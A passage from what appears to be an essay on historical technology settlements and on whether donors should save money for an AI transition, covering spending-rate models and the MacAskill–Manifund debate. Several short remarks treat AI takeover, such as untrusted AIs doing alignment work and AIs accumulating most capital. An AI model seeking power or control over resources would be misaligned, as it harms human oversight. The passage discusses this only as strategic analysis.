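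Parliament reached the settlement in stages. In 1833, it barred children under nine from most textile mills and appointed inspectors. It limited women and teenagers to a ten-hour day in 1847, extended the vote to many working men in 1867 and 1884, and gave trade unions secure legal status in 1871. It could have acted much earlier, since it had considered and rejected a minimum wage for cotton weavers in 1808.

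The dates suggest that this settlement was not the main reason prosperity spread. Acemoglu and Johnson say that prosperity was probably widely shared only after about 1850, which was still before most working men could vote. New kinds of jobs, beginning with the railways, must explain a good deal of the improvement. But laws could have spared people a lot of hardship in the meantime, which was long enough for a weaver aged 20 in 1806 to reach 64.

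Factory owners gained political power well before their workers did. Workers eventually gained some too, partly because employers needed their labour and could not easily replace all of them. People whose work AI can do may not have that advantage.

### Printing

By 1500, about 45 years after Gutenberg printed his Bible, more than 200 European towns had printing presses. When Martin Luther attacked the Church's sale of indulgences in 1517, printers spread his arguments across Germany within weeks. The Reformation had other causes, but earlier critics of the Church had no comparable way to reach the public.

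German rulers attempted a religious settlement twice. The Peace of Augsburg in 1555 let each prince choose between Catholicism and Lutheranism for his territory, but it left out Calvinists, which contributed to the Thirty Years' War, in which several million people died. The Peace of Westphalia in 1648 included Calvinists and settled most disputes over church property and public worship according to who had held them in 1624. Like the NPT's cut-off date, the year was negotiated. Protestants wanted 1618, before their worst defeats, and Catholics wanted a later year. These rules lasted until the Holy Roman Empire ended in 1806, and the religious map they protected was still recognisable in the twentieth century.

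Printers took no part in either negotiation. The press was too cheap and spread too quickly for its first users to control, so the princes who already held territory made the settlement. Their subjects had little say, and smaller groups such as the Anabaptists got no protection.

Copyright took even longer. From 1557, a London guild called the Stationers' Company controlled most English printing, which also helped the Crown censor books. The licensing law lapsed in 1695, and a statute of 1710 gave new books 14 years of protection, renewable once if the author was still alive. London's booksellers claimed that they also had a permanent right under older law. A court agreed in 1769, and the House of Lords did not overrule it until 1774, so permanent copyright was a real possibility. Copyright still expires, but in many countries it now lasts for 70 years after the author's death.

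### Ocean-going ships

In this case the settlement followed almost at once. Columbus returned from the Caribbean in March 1493, and by June 1494 Spain and Portugal had agreed at Tordesillas to divide the newly found lands along a line in the Atlantic. The Pope had proposed a line 100 leagues west of the Azores and the Cape Verde Islands, but Portugal got it moved to 370 leagues west of Cape Verde. This put eastern Brazil on the Portuguese side six years before the first recorded Portuguese landing there. More than 200 million people now live in Brazil, a Portuguese-speaking country that might otherwise have been Spanish.

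England, France and the Dutch had not agreed to the Treaty of Tordesillas and founded colonies wherever they could. Portuguese settlers also moved far west of the treaty's line, and in 1750 Spain and Portugal replaced the line with borders based mostly on who occupied what. The treaty still mattered because it had given Portugal its foothold in South America.

The arrival of the ships mattered far more than the treaty to the people already living in the Americas, who had no part in negotiating it. Disease, war and forced labour killed most of them within about 150 years, and no line between Spain and Portugal would have prevented the epidemics. Better rules on forced labour could have saved some of them. Spain tried to impose such rules in 1542, but colonists in Peru rebelled and killed the viceroy who came to enforce them, and the Crown withdrew some of the most important rules.

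### Critical junctures and who gets to decide

Political scientists call periods of this kind critical junctures. Giovanni Capoccia and Daniel Kelemen defined one in 2007 as a relatively short period in which people's choices are much more likely than usual to affect the outcome of interest. The period is short relative to how long the result lasts. The Americans and their allies worked on the UN Charter for about three and a half years, and it has lasted 81, about 23 times as long. For the Treaty of Tordesillas the ratio is about 200, but several countries ignored the treaty for most of that time. How long an agreement lasts on paper is therefore a poor measure of its effect.

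On this definition, a period can be a critical juncture even if nothing changes, as long as change was a real possibility. According to the theory, results last because a settlement gives some people both an advantage and the means to defend it. For example, the permanent members of the Security Council can veto any attempt to remove their veto.

Zaidi and Dafoe find that radical proposals became more acceptable in 1945 and 1946 because a spectacularly disruptive technology had arrived and people felt that ordinary politics had failed. Ideas that would have seemed naive a few years earlier became official American policy. But much of the support was shallow, and by mid-1946 the government was negotiating mainly for propaganda, which suggests that people who hope to use such an opening may have only months.

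The cases give some support to the idea of later hinges. The clearest example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which came 23 years after the first nuclear test. Even then, an earlier cut-off date could still have kept China out of the recognized nuclear-weapon states. The line drawn at Tordesillas also decided a great deal, but it came only two years after Columbus's first crossing. However, the first countries with ocean-going fleets or nuclear weapons largely chose who would negotiate, as the gatekeeping argument predicts. Printing is the main exception, apparently because others could easily copy the technology. If rivals can soon match the leading AI systems, the first company or country to build them will have less control over what follows.

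Institutions that existed before a technology arrived can also determine the result. Acemoglu and Johnson have argued, with the political scientist James Robinson, that trade across the Atlantic enriched English and Dutch merchants, who used their wealth to limit royal power. Spain and Portugal had similar ships, but their existing institutions let the monarchs control the trade, so it strengthened the monarchs instead. If AI works the same way, the best time to improve a later settlement may be before AGI arrives.

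### How much the cases can prove

These cases were chosen for their famous settlements, so they may overstate how much settlements matter in general. Such a selection easily misses attempts that failed. Between 1920 and 1945 there were serious proposals to put aviation under international control, but countries kept their own air forces and few people now remember the idea. A proper test would need a list of important technologies drawn up without regard to what happened afterwards.

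Hindsight also makes past choices look more influential than they were. Portugal's negotiators at Tordesillas may have had no idea that Brazil existed. If so, securing the extra 270 leagues was like the ferryman's choice between the two families, because it had enormous consequences that nobody could have foreseen. Similarly, historians can say that France's seat was contingent, but a donor in 1945 would have struggled to tell whether it would make the next century better or worse.

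The cases are also very few, and they are not independent. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that the whole episode they study is in some ways a single observation, which one large shock could have changed. The Charter and the NPT came within 25 years of each other and involved many of the same governments. The oldest settlement here is little more than 500 years old, so none can show that an effect would last for a million years. Hatz replies to a related objection, that AI and nuclear weapons are too different to compare, by arguing that it is useful to learn why a nuclear policy would fail for AI. That is a good reason to study the cases, but it does not justify treating them as a forecast.

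None of these technologies could enforce its own settlement, which is their most important difference from transformative AI. Printing presses could not be used to check whether a prince was tolerating Calvinists, nor nuclear bombs to inspect a uranium mine. Spain's rules on forced labour failed in Peru because the viceroy needed the cooperation of colonists who wanted to keep their workers. With soldiers and officials that reliably followed orders, the Crown could have enforced either those rules or slavery for centuries.

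## Whether money saved for the transition would do more good than money spent now

The first people to argue for saving money had very long waits in mind. Wiblin, Lempel and Harris (2020), in *Phil Trammell on how becoming a 'patient philanthropist'*, calculate that $1,000 invested at 5% a year becomes about $17 million in 200 years, which is the 17,000-fold growth that MacAskill relied on in 2022. If the decisive moments are only a decade away, ordinary compound interest adds little, since the same $1,000 becomes about $1,630.

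In their interview, Trammell uses land to show how cheaply a patient person can buy influence over the distant future. A hundred-year lease costs about 90% as much as owning the land, so someone who buys a field and immediately leases it out for a century pays only about 10% of the price to control it after the lease ends. If prices followed the same pattern, control from the 200th year onwards would cost 1%, but control from the tenth year onwards would still cost about 79%. Distant control is cheap because most people care little about what happens long after they die, and someone who waits only ten years hardly benefits from that.

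Trammell thought in 2020 that patient donors should hold back even during the COVID pandemic, because most of its harm would fall within a few years. He advised them to wait until they were richer or a crisis came with unusually long-lasting effects. If AI could make a government or a constitution permanent, the AI transition is that kind of crisis, so even a patient donor might want to spend heavily on it.

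### The parts of Trammell's model

The model in Trammell (2020) lets interest rates, the cost of doing good and the discount rate all change over time. A simplified version adds up the expected good that a donor does in each year t:

V = Σ (1 − δ)ᵗ θₜ u(xₜ)

Here xₜ is what the donor spends in year t, and the rest earns interest. The function u describes how quickly the returns to extra spending diminish, and θₜ is influentialness. δ is the yearly chance that a catastrophe or an early lock-in makes the savings useless, so the chance that they are still useful in year t is (1 − δ)ᵗ.

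The answer depends heavily on u. Suppose influentialness never changes and every doubling of spending adds the same amount of good. The best plan is then to spend a fraction of the fund each year equal to the yearly risk, δ, so a donor who faces a 2% risk should spend 2%. The interest rate makes no difference, because a higher rate leaves more money to spend later but each extra dollar then does proportionally less good.

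If good instead rises with the square root of spending, returns diminish more slowly. At 5% interest and a 2% yearly risk, waiting a year before spending the whole fund then multiplies its expected good by √1.05 × 0.98, or about 1.004. The same is true every later year, so the donor never spends anything. In practice, the wait would eventually end, perhaps because the fund had grown large enough to use up the good opportunities or because an exceptionally influential time had arrived.

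### A rule for one more dollar

A donor who only wants to know what to do with the next dollar can use a much simpler test. Suppose that a dollar does one unit of good if the donor gives it away now. If the donor invests it instead, it becomes G dollars. There is a chance p that the donor can still use them when the time comes, and each of them then does r times as much good as a dollar does today. The expected good from saving is p × G × r, so it is better to save if

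p × G × r > 1

If money grows tenfold and has an even chance of remaining usable, saving is better as long as r, the good a later dollar does relative to a dollar today, is above 0.2. The donor should therefore wait even if a later dollar would do only a quarter as much good. With ordinary growth over ten years, the growth factor G is about 1.6, and saving is better only if r is above about 0.7, even with a 90% chance of being able to use the money.

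Estimating the three numbers separately is risky because they tend to move together. Suppose there is an even chance of an AI boom in which savings grow 20-fold, but so much other money arrives that each dollar does only a twentieth as much good as it does now. If there is no boom, savings don't grow and a dollar does as much good as it does now. The average of G is 10.5 and the average of r is 0.525, which multiply to about 5.5 and make saving look excellent. But G × r is 1 in both cases, so the donor gains nothing by waiting.

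### The case for spending during the intelligence explosion

In *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, a Forethought podcast conversation this summer about research still in progress, MacAskill and his colleague Tom Davidson argued that donors should wait a short time before spending. They argue that donors who take transformative AI seriously should expect very large investment returns, plausibly 10-fold to 100-fold, because the market doesn't seem to have priced it in. They also argue that donors don't need to spend everything before AGI arrives, and that most philanthropic money should be spent during the intelligence explosion, when it can do more.

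Some recent returns have been very large. Anthropic has said it will put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund. *The Fine Print of AI Philanthropy* (Pillai, 2026) values those shares at $48 billion, which implies $960 billion for the whole company, up from the $300 billion people were discussing less than a year earlier. But a further tenfold rise would make Anthropic worth almost $10 trillion, and a hundredfold rise would make it worth most of what the world now produces in a year. A hundredfold return would probably require either a far larger economy or shares in companies that are still small.

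MacAskill and Davidson expect later money to do a lot of good mainly because it could buy AI labour. A charity today can't find a thousand biosecurity researchers, and it would struggle to manage them if it could. Once AIs can do the work, it could run as many copies as it could afford. Donors could direct these AIs to work on biodefence, information security and AI interpretability, and on neglected subjects that need no laboratory, such as population ethics and the theory of how to combine people's preferences. Donors might also find what Forethought calls "crazy philanthropic bargains", because prices would change quickly and large institutions would be slow to react.

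MacAskill worries that learning to do large-scale philanthropy well may require successive real-world attempts, a process that extra thinking can't speed up. If so, a foundation that had saved $10 billion and never made a large grant would have to learn how to give while the most important decisions were already under way.

The plan also needs enough time between the arrival of useful AI workers and superintelligence. In research on timelines published in January, MacAskill expected this period to be short if AI research became fully automated by the end of 2027. A shorter wait for returns might therefore also leave donors less time to spend them.

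### Crowding by other donors

Manifund, which runs a platform for charitable funding, gives the most detailed reply in *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*. It had seen a draft in which MacAskill estimated that a large donor might want to give away 5% of their current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. Manifund thinks 30–50% would be better.

Its main argument is that other donors' money will grow just as fast. Many future donors already hold shares in AI companies and have promised to give, but can't sell yet. In Manifund's example, a donor who gives $1 billion this year provides half of all philanthropic funding. If the donor waits until the money has grown tenfold, $100 billion a year of other people's giving will also have become $1 trillion a year, and the donor's $10 billion will be only 1% of the total. If a donor's impact is proportional to their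 share of all giving, waiting makes the money one-fiftieth as effective.

That "if" is the crux. Sharing out a fixed amount of influence is a reasonable way to think about an election, in which one side's spending offsets the other's. It is a poor way to think about research, where a field with 500 times as much money should produce more in total. In the example, total giving rises from $2 billion to about $1 trillion a year. How much one more dollar does then depends on how quickly returns diminish:

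| Returns to total giving | Good done by a later dollar, if opportunities are as good as now | Good done by the $10 that $1 becomes | Saving wins if later opportunities are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each doubling adds the same amount | 0.002 | 0.02 | more than 50 times as good |
| Good rises with the square root | 0.045 | 0.45 | more than 2.2 times as good |
| No diminishing returns | 1 | 10 | more than a tenth as good |

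The first row gives the same result as Manifund's assumption about shares. In the second, cheap AI labour could easily make saving the better choice. Nobody has measured which row best describes work on digital minds or space governance, and the answer may differ between the two fields.

Manifund's totals are also higher than most estimates. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) puts the next wave of funding at $40 billion a year and reports that it depends on two companies' stock-market listings. *Tech IPOs could deliver tens of billions to effective-altruist philanthropy* (Dina, 2026) expects tens of billions in total. If the pool were $40 billion a year before growth, the donor's share would fall to about 2.5% instead of 1%, and the argument would hardly change.

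The money has since started to become available. After Anthropic's listing, MacAskill told *The Sunday Times* to expect "a huge unlock of charitable money" in stages over the next year (quoted in nescio13, *On Existential Risk, and Michael Nielsen’s Future*, 2026). Much of the crowding may therefore happen before any intelligence explosion, and donors who wanted to give before the crowding have little time left.

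One of the largest funders is already acting on similar reasoning. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, had planned to give $175 million in 2026 to charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell, but in July it raised this to $1 billion. *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) explains that Coefficient Giving did this mainly because it expected more money later, from its own main donors and from others. It wants to fill the best gaps while they are still cheap to fill and to give charities time to grow. Alexander Berger, who runs the organisation, reported that it had directed just over $1 billion to all causes in 2025.

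This is good evidence that experienced funders take crowding seriously, but it concerns vaccines and bed nets. Coefficient Giving also expects that AI, if all goes well, will make the world so much richer that fewer people will need such help. The need for money could instead grow in areas like space law or AI rights, where the important decisions may not have come up yet.

### Spending now to be able to spend later

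Manifund also argues that early money gives new organisations the time they need to work out what to do, test it and earn people's trust, and lets donors find out which kinds of grant work. It doubts that going quickly from giving small amounts to giving enormous ones works well in practice, and names MacKenzie Scott as the classic example of someone who has done it. Coefficient Giving's *We're Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) also asks whether there will be enough concrete plans, and leaders ready to carry them out, when billions of dollars arrive.

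MacAskill agrees with much of this. He divides a donor's options into funding what they would have funded anyway, investing to give more later, and spending now in ways that will let them give more effectively at the crucial time. He thinks the last will often look best. Manifund replies that most ordinary grants already have that effect, since nearly any grant to a good organisation helps it grow. The gap between 5% and 50% is therefore partly a disagreement about how to classify a grant that trains researchers. Mogensen had a similar difficulty separating investment from direct work.

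MacAskill and Manifund disagree about how many good opportunities exist today. MacAskill thinks the opportunities worth funding add up to perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Manifund points to the 2026 American election, on which it expected people to spend $20 billion, and argues that having wise leaders in office during the intelligence explosion would be extremely valuable. Electing good leaders could matter a great deal, but an election is also the clearest case of crowding. If influence is proportional to a donor's share of the spending, as Manifund reasons, a $1 billion donor would have bought only about 5% of the influence.

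Manifund also thinks that a donor who waits for AIs that can replace people, then gives them hundreds of billions of dollars to solve alignment, is more or less letting AI take over. This is a serious objection to saving money for alignment research, because the donor would have to trust the AIs before the research had shown they were trustworthy. The objection is weaker for work that people can check, such as designing protective equipment for a pandemic.

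Some work can't wait, however cheap AI labour becomes. A commenter on Manifund's post gives the examples of growing crops in simulated nuclear-winter conditions, which would still take a season, and building pilot factories. The commenter argues that the world needs this kind of resilience well before AGI because the risks of nuclear war and pandemics will rise as AGI approaches.

### Whether the best opportunities will have passed

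The writer Zvi Mowshowitz rejected MacAskill's advice outright. He thinks the saved money will do little good by the time it is available. Either everyone will be dead, or humanity will have lost in some other way, or things will be going well and funding will be abundant. In the last case, he wrote, "the points of highest leverage will be gone". Under the rule, the first two outcomes make p low and the third makes r low, so even a hundredfold return might not be enough. He also objects that investing in AI companies may bring the danger sooner.

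Carol N (2026), who posted Manifund's reply, thinks they differ because they expect different things if humanity survives. MacAskill believes futures in which humanity survives vary enormously in value. If so, aiming for the best of these futures could be worth more than preventing extinction, and how to aim for them may be clearer once the intelligence explosion has begun.

This helps explain the disagreement more than it settles it. A wide spread of possible futures makes a late decision important, but a saver also needs to be able to influence it. If a few people had already taken control of the world's armies and written its constitution, r would be close to zero however much depended on what they did next. MacAskill proposes spending during the explosion, which might come before that point, while Mowshowitz's three outcomes mostly describe the world afterwards. Mowshowitz's objection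 is therefore strongest if the transition takes weeks, and much weaker if it takes a decade and the main settlements come near the end, as in the staged view of the future.

### How much to spend each year

A few people have tried to calculate the best rate of spending on AI safety. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* uses a toy model in which all donors act together and choose once a decade how much of their capital to spend on research. AGI arrives at an unknown date. If the donors haven't paid for enough research by then, everyone dies. If they have, everyone survives and the donors get value from whatever money they have left.

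If there is an even chance of AGI by about 2050, the best spending rate peaks at around 3% a year. If the median date is ten years away, it rises to 5% for the first decade. If it is 100 years away, the donors should spend nothing for 50 years and then about 1% a year. In an earlier version of the model, leftover money had no value, and in some conditions the best plan was to spend all of it. So the low rates depend partly on the assumption that money will be worth having after AGI. The model also assumes that donors can instantly turn any amount of money into research, which makes waiting look better than it is.

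Cook and Corlouer (2022) reach higher figures in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, tentatively concluding that funders as a group should spend at least 5% of their capital on AI risk each year, and in some cases up to 35%. Their model treats research and influence over AI developers as stocks that donors build up over time. It also allows for a "fire alarm", a clear warning shortly before AGI. They found that spending just over 1% a year, roughly the usual rate at the time, could do as much as 40% worse than the best schedule.

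This year's rival proposals are easier to compare as yearly rates. MacAskill's proposal to spend 5% of today's budget between August 2026 and the end of 2029 is about 1.5% a year, while Manifund's 30–50% is roughly 9–15% a year. Manifund's rate is within Cook and Corlouer's range, but MacAskill's is well below it and below the toy model's 5% for a ten-year timeline. Both models came before the argument for tenfold returns, however, and sufficiently high returns could justify a lower rate. A donor who doubts those returns has little reason to go as low as 1.5%.

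### Short and long timelines

In Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), MacAskill and Mia Taylor question the common assumption that donors should concentrate on the possibility that AI arrives very soon, when few others are ready and the danger is greatest. They compare how much good a given effort would do, which they call its leverage, in worlds where AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. To decide what to do, a donor has to multiply the leverage in each world by that world's probability.

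Preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the future without one would be good. MacAskill and Taylor each estimated the chance of avoiding several other failures, such as fewer than 20 people controlling nearly everything, and multiplied the results together:

| Automated AI research by | Taylor's estimate | MacAskill's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

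(Taylor's separate estimates for 2045 actually multiply to about 0.16.) The 2027 figures are lower than those for 2035 mainly because a sudden transition makes extreme concentration of power more likely. The 2045 figures are lower mainly because MacAskill and Taylor expect authoritarian governments, especially China's, to have more influence by then. By these estimates, preventing a takeover is worth about 30–50% more in the 2035 world than in the 2027 world.

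MacAskill and Taylor think experienced researchers and policymakers who can start today should probably still focus on the short timeline, because they can reduce the risk much more there. Funders, however, would struggle to find projects that could use tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two. The effective altruism community's resources have grown by 10–25% a year, and at that pace they would be about two to six times as large after eight years. Funders trying to prevent a takeover should therefore focus on worlds where the transition comes closer to 2035. People trying to improve the future after survival should tentatively focus on worlds where it comes around 2045, partly because survival is more likely in those worlds.

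MacAskill and Taylor call many of their inputs "illegible guesses" and say that they might have reached a different order on another day. The probabilities have also changed since January, and the AI Futures Project's forecasters now favour 2027. If a donor considers the 2027 world twice as likely as the 2035 one and could reduce takeover risk equally in both, the higher probability outweighs even MacAskill's 54% advantage for 2035, and the donor should prepare for 2027. The donor would have reason to focus on 2035 only if money could do much more by then.

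### What falling share prices do to the argument

Tenfold growth is a hope, and the shares it depends on are very volatile. 24/7 Wall St. reported in December that an index of chip companies' shares had lost a quarter of its value over October and November. A saver who held those shares would need r to be a third higher than before to justify having waited. Two months of losses are weak evidence about the next five years, but they show that G can be less than 1.

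In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (2026), Austin Chen asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose something like 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter reported that Claude put the chance at 10%, and said their own guess would have been higher. If there were a 10% chance of an 80% loss and a 90% chance of a tenfold gain, the money would still grow about ninefold on average. The risk of such a crash would therefore not rule out saving by itself, though it matters more if a donor expects only a doubling.

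A crash in AI shares would also change how much good each dollar could do. Chen suspects that the main funders of AI safety are heavily exposed to these shares, so their giving would fall at the same time. A donor who had kept money elsewhere could then find excellent organisations short of funds, and each dollar might do far more than it does now. But a crash could also mean that AI was advancing more slowly than expected, which would make the work less urgent. A mixture of investments seems sensible for a donor who wants to be useful in both cases, even though it gives up some of the return that made saving attractive.

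### Small donors

MacAskill and Davidson think the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors. A foundation with $10 billion soon runs out of excellent grants and has to choose between saving and funding mediocre ones. Somebody with $10,000 can give all of it to the best small project they know, perhaps one that a large foundation has overlooked. Small donors may also be unable to buy shares in private AI companies, which might offer the highest returns.

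In *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* (2025), Jeff Kaufman, who normally gives 50% of his income, considered drawing on his savings to give more. He expected many Anthropic employees with similar aims to become rich soon, and thought that money given before theirs arrived would probably do much more good than money given afterward.

*Do short AI timelines demand short Giving timelines?* (ScienceMon, 2025) also favours giving now, to global health. Its author, a biologist who had pledged to give to charity, reasons that if superintelligence goes horribly, they won't be alive to help anyone in 2040, and if it goes wonderfully, nobody will need their help much. One reply pointed out that there are outcomes in between. AI might leave billions of people without work or savings while making investors richer, in which case saved money would be both more plentiful and badly needed.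 Tristan Cook guessed that capital would probably not be useful after superintelligence and favoured giving faster.

The advice to small donors differs from Trammell's findings because his models assume that the other funders are impatient. He found that the relative gain from waiting is greatest for a patient donor with only a tiny share of the funding. Trammell (2021), in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, also found that patient funders often do best to invest everything for long periods. In his models, the other funders spend early and leave too little for later, so a small patient donor can save for the years they neglect. But today's large AI fortunes are arriving late, and many of their owners may hold them until the transition. If they do, the neglected years are the ones before the money arrives, and a small donor can do more by giving now.

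## Which kinds of influence can be carried through the transition

Money is the easiest kind of influence to save, because a donor can invest it for ten years and check how much is there. But people also affect large decisions through their skills, reputations, institutions, knowledge and legal agreements, and increasingly through the values they train into AI systems. Once AI does most work, some of these will be worth more and others almost nothing, however carefully people preserve them.

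| Kind of influence | How people store it | What destroys it | Value once AI does most work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | Shares, land, endowments | Taxes, confiscation, crashes | Rises if property rights survive |
| Skilled labour | Training and practice | AI that does the job for less | Falls, perhaps to almost nothing |
| Political standing | Offices, allies, supporters | Lost elections, coups | Rises for whoever commands AI forces, falls for most others |
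| Trusted institutions | Staff, records, reputation | Scandal, capture, changes of purpose | Probably rises, because trust is slow to earn |
| Knowledge | Publications, data, memory | New discoveries, neglect | Falls if AI can quickly rediscover it |
| Legal commitments | Treaties, laws, contracts | Repeal, lack of enforcement | Rises if AIs enforce them |
| Values in AI systems | Model weights, training documents | Retraining, replacement by new models | Rises as AIs do more |

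### Whether capital will matter more

Money often fails to buy results today because the right people are scarce. Jeff Bezos founded the rocket company Blue Origin two years before Elon Musk founded SpaceX, and Blue Origin had more money for most of its history, but SpaceX far outperformed it. If money could buy AI labour, as MacAskill and Davidson expect, the shortage of good people would matter much less.

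*Capital in the 22nd Century*, by Trammell and Patel, explains why owners of capital would also get a larger share of income. In rich countries, 20–40% of income has historically gone to them and the rest to workers. Capital and labour are used together, and a third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands. So when owners accumulate more capital, each unit earns less and wages rise. If robots could use the extra hammers, this would stop, and capital's share would rise towards 100%.

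This change would roughly triple an existing owner's share of the world's income, but it would not by itself help that owner gain on others. A foundation with a millionth of the world's capital gets about 0.3 millionths of the world's income if capital earns 30% of it, and one millionth if capital earns everything. To gain on other owners, the foundation would have to save more than they do. Trammell and Patel expect foundations that commit to spending slowly to do well for this reason. American law generally requires foundations to spend at least 5% of their assets a year, but that would slow their growth only a little if capital returned 30% a year. If a foundation spent 5% a year and other owners spent 10%, its share of all capital would more than double in 20 years.

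Governments might tax these gains away. Trammell and Patel favour a steep tax on capital, but they expect owners to move their investments to countries that tax it less. In November, Californians rejected a one-time 5% tax on most of billionaires' wealth (Kaplow, 2026, *California voters defeat billionaire tax proposal that divided Democrats*). Billionaires spent $378 million to defeat the tax, and its supporters plan to try again in 2028 (Hwang, 2026, *Billionaires spent $378 million to kill California’s wealth tax. It worked*). That spending is about what the tax would have cost one person with $7.6 billion. Voters also passed a measure that makes such a tax much harder to enact (ABC News, 2026, *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback*). Billionaires can evidently still protect their wealth in a democracy, though in this case they had to win a vote.

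Owners might also lose their property altogether. Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, objects that Trammell and Patel assume people will stay in control and property rights will survive. He expects that if voters kept control despite extreme inequality, they would tax or confiscate the largest fortunes. If voters lost control, whoever took it would decide who kept what. He quotes Yudkowsky, who compares relying on human property law against a superintelligence to writing "I OWN YOU" on a card and waving it at the sea. Trammell and Patel suggest that people who are no longer needed for production might still have a say if they could do enough damage, but a charitable foundation could hardly rely on that.

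Even if the law protected owners, the rest of the economy might outgrow them. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) compares them to the feudal aristocracy during the Industrial Revolution. Many British landowners kept their estates, but farming fell from about a third of national income in 1801 to less than a tenth in 1901, and in 1911 the House of Lords lost its veto over most laws. Mowshowitz adds that if AIs could own property, the AIs that invested best would end up with nearly all the capital.

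The comparison should worry someone who owns the wrong assets more than an investor who can buy shares in whatever grows. Many landowners profited from coal and railways. Investing in whatever grows may become harder, though. Trammell and Patel report that private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%, and small investors can rarely buy shares in these firms. Capital therefore seems most useful in the part of the transition when AIs can do most work but courts still protect human owners.

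### The bargaining power of AI researchers

AI researchers have influence because their employers need them, but they can't save it the way they can save their salaries. They can refuse to build something or threaten to leave now, but a threat to stop work in 2030 will have no effect if AIs are doing the work by then. Lovely points out in *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak* that if researchers succeed in automating their own work, they will lose this power before the rest of us lose ours. OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern" (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026), and some researchers already worry that their bargaining power will shrink (Axios, *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*, 2026).

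Some AI workers are using their power now. In July, a thousand employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies signed a letter asking the US government for regulation (Washenko, 2026, *AI company employees petition US government for regulation*). Google DeepMind's British staff voted in May to unionise, but a formal ballot on whether the union will negotiate for 1,200 London employees is still to come (Steinhorn, 2026, *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*). The organisers want staff to have the right to refuse projects on ethical grounds. They have also considered "research strikes", in which staff would keep making minor updates but withhold work that would significantly improve Google's models.

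*AI safety has 12 months left* argues that people who care about safety should use their remaining leverage to build lasting technical and social structures. DeepMind's founders tried something similar when they sold the company to Google in 2014. Lovely recounts that they turned down a Facebook offer that would have paid them twice as much. In return, Google agreed that militaries would never use DeepMind's technology and that an independent ethics board would govern any AGI it built. The board met once, in 2015. The founders tried to break away in 2017, but stayed after Google raised their pay. This year Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI for "any lawful use" in classified work.

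Even if Google always respected its researchers' right to refuse projects, that right would achieve little once Google could give the refused work to an AI. Researchers who want their influence to last would do better to demand limits on what the company may do and an outside body that can enforce them.

### Influence stored in institutions, knowledge and AI systems

Trusted institutions may keep their influence better than the people who build them. The International Committee of the Red Cross, founded in 1863, earned governments' trust over decades, and the 1949 Geneva Conventions turned that trust into a legal right to visit prisoners of war. AI could write an excellent charter for a new inspection body in seconds, but it couldn't give that body an eighty-year record of fair inspections.

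Knowledge is more likely to lose its value, because AI may soon be able to rediscover much of it. But an AI can't work out what a delegation privately said it would accept in 2027 unless somebody wrote it down. Such records are easy to keep and may be impossible to recreate.

Instilling values in AI systems could be the most powerful way to carry influence through the transition, because a single model may do the work of millions of people. But these values are easy to lose, because companies often replace their models, and the next model will have the same values only if its developers want it to and know how to train it. Lindsey's finding that character training often changes behaviour only in narrow contexts is a reason to doubt that developers know how. MacAskill suggested in his interview with Wiblin that an AI would be less likely to be entirely loyal to one head of state if several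 countries wrote its constitution together. Joint drafting might also help the constitution last, since each country would have a reason to object if another changed it. But people who are unsure of their own values should hesitate to preserve them this way. They could instead ask developers to train for honesty and a willingness to accept correction.

### Value drift and the record of long-lived trusts

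People who save for a later decision may stop caring about it before it arrives, a gradual change of aims called value drift. A saver with a 5% chance each year of abandoning the original aim would have a 60% chance of still holding it after ten years and an 8% chance after fifty.

In their conversation for Forethought, MacAskill and Davidson discuss one remedy, which is to give the money irrevocably to an independent foundation with its own constitution, so that the donor can't later spend it on themselves. But the trustees can drift too. Philanthropy Roundtable, an organisation for American donors, warns that however clearly a donor writes down their intentions, there is "no firm legal barrier" to a large change in a permanent foundation's mission.

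The Ford Foundation is the usual example. Henry Ford distrusted professional charity, but the foundation he and his son set up in 1936 became one of the world's largest professional grant-makers after his death. Ford's grandson resigned from its board in 1976, complaining that it neglected the capitalism that had paid for it. The Adam Smith Institute's *The Betrayal of Founders* treats this change as a failure. Someone who prefers the foundation's later aims could call it moral progress, and a donor who doubts their own values might want to allow such changes.

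Strict rules can be just as harmful. The trust that funds the Milton Hershey School in Pennsylvania spends about $90,000 a year on each of its 2,100 students and still has an annual surplus of more than $850 million, according to News From The States. That surplus is more than four times what it spends on the students. A court let the trust pay $50 million towards a medical school in 1963, but a 1999 petition to spend $25 million on training teachers for at-risk children failed.

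A permanent fund also depends on the state. Medieval English donors left money for priests to say masses for their souls forever, and in 1547 Parliament abolished these endowments and took their property. It exempted the colleges of Oxford and Cambridge, some of which still hold medieval gifts. *Perhaps the many failed philanthropies were not meant to be permanent?* argues that donors usually intended their gifts to last, and that legal systems stopped enforcing their wishes. Yet a 1601 English law gave courts the power to enforce the terms of charitable gifts, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Dead billionaires whose foundations are thriving today can thank Henry VIII*. A donor in 1540 could hardly have predicted both the 1547 abolition and the 1601 law.

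Benjamin Franklin's attempt at long-term influence worked better than most. When he died in 1790, he left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia, to lend to young tradesmen and let grow for up to 200 years. By 1990 Boston's fund held nearly $5 million and Philadelphia's about $2 million, although the terms were the same. The money lasted, but few young tradesmen still served the apprenticeships Franklin had required of borrowers.

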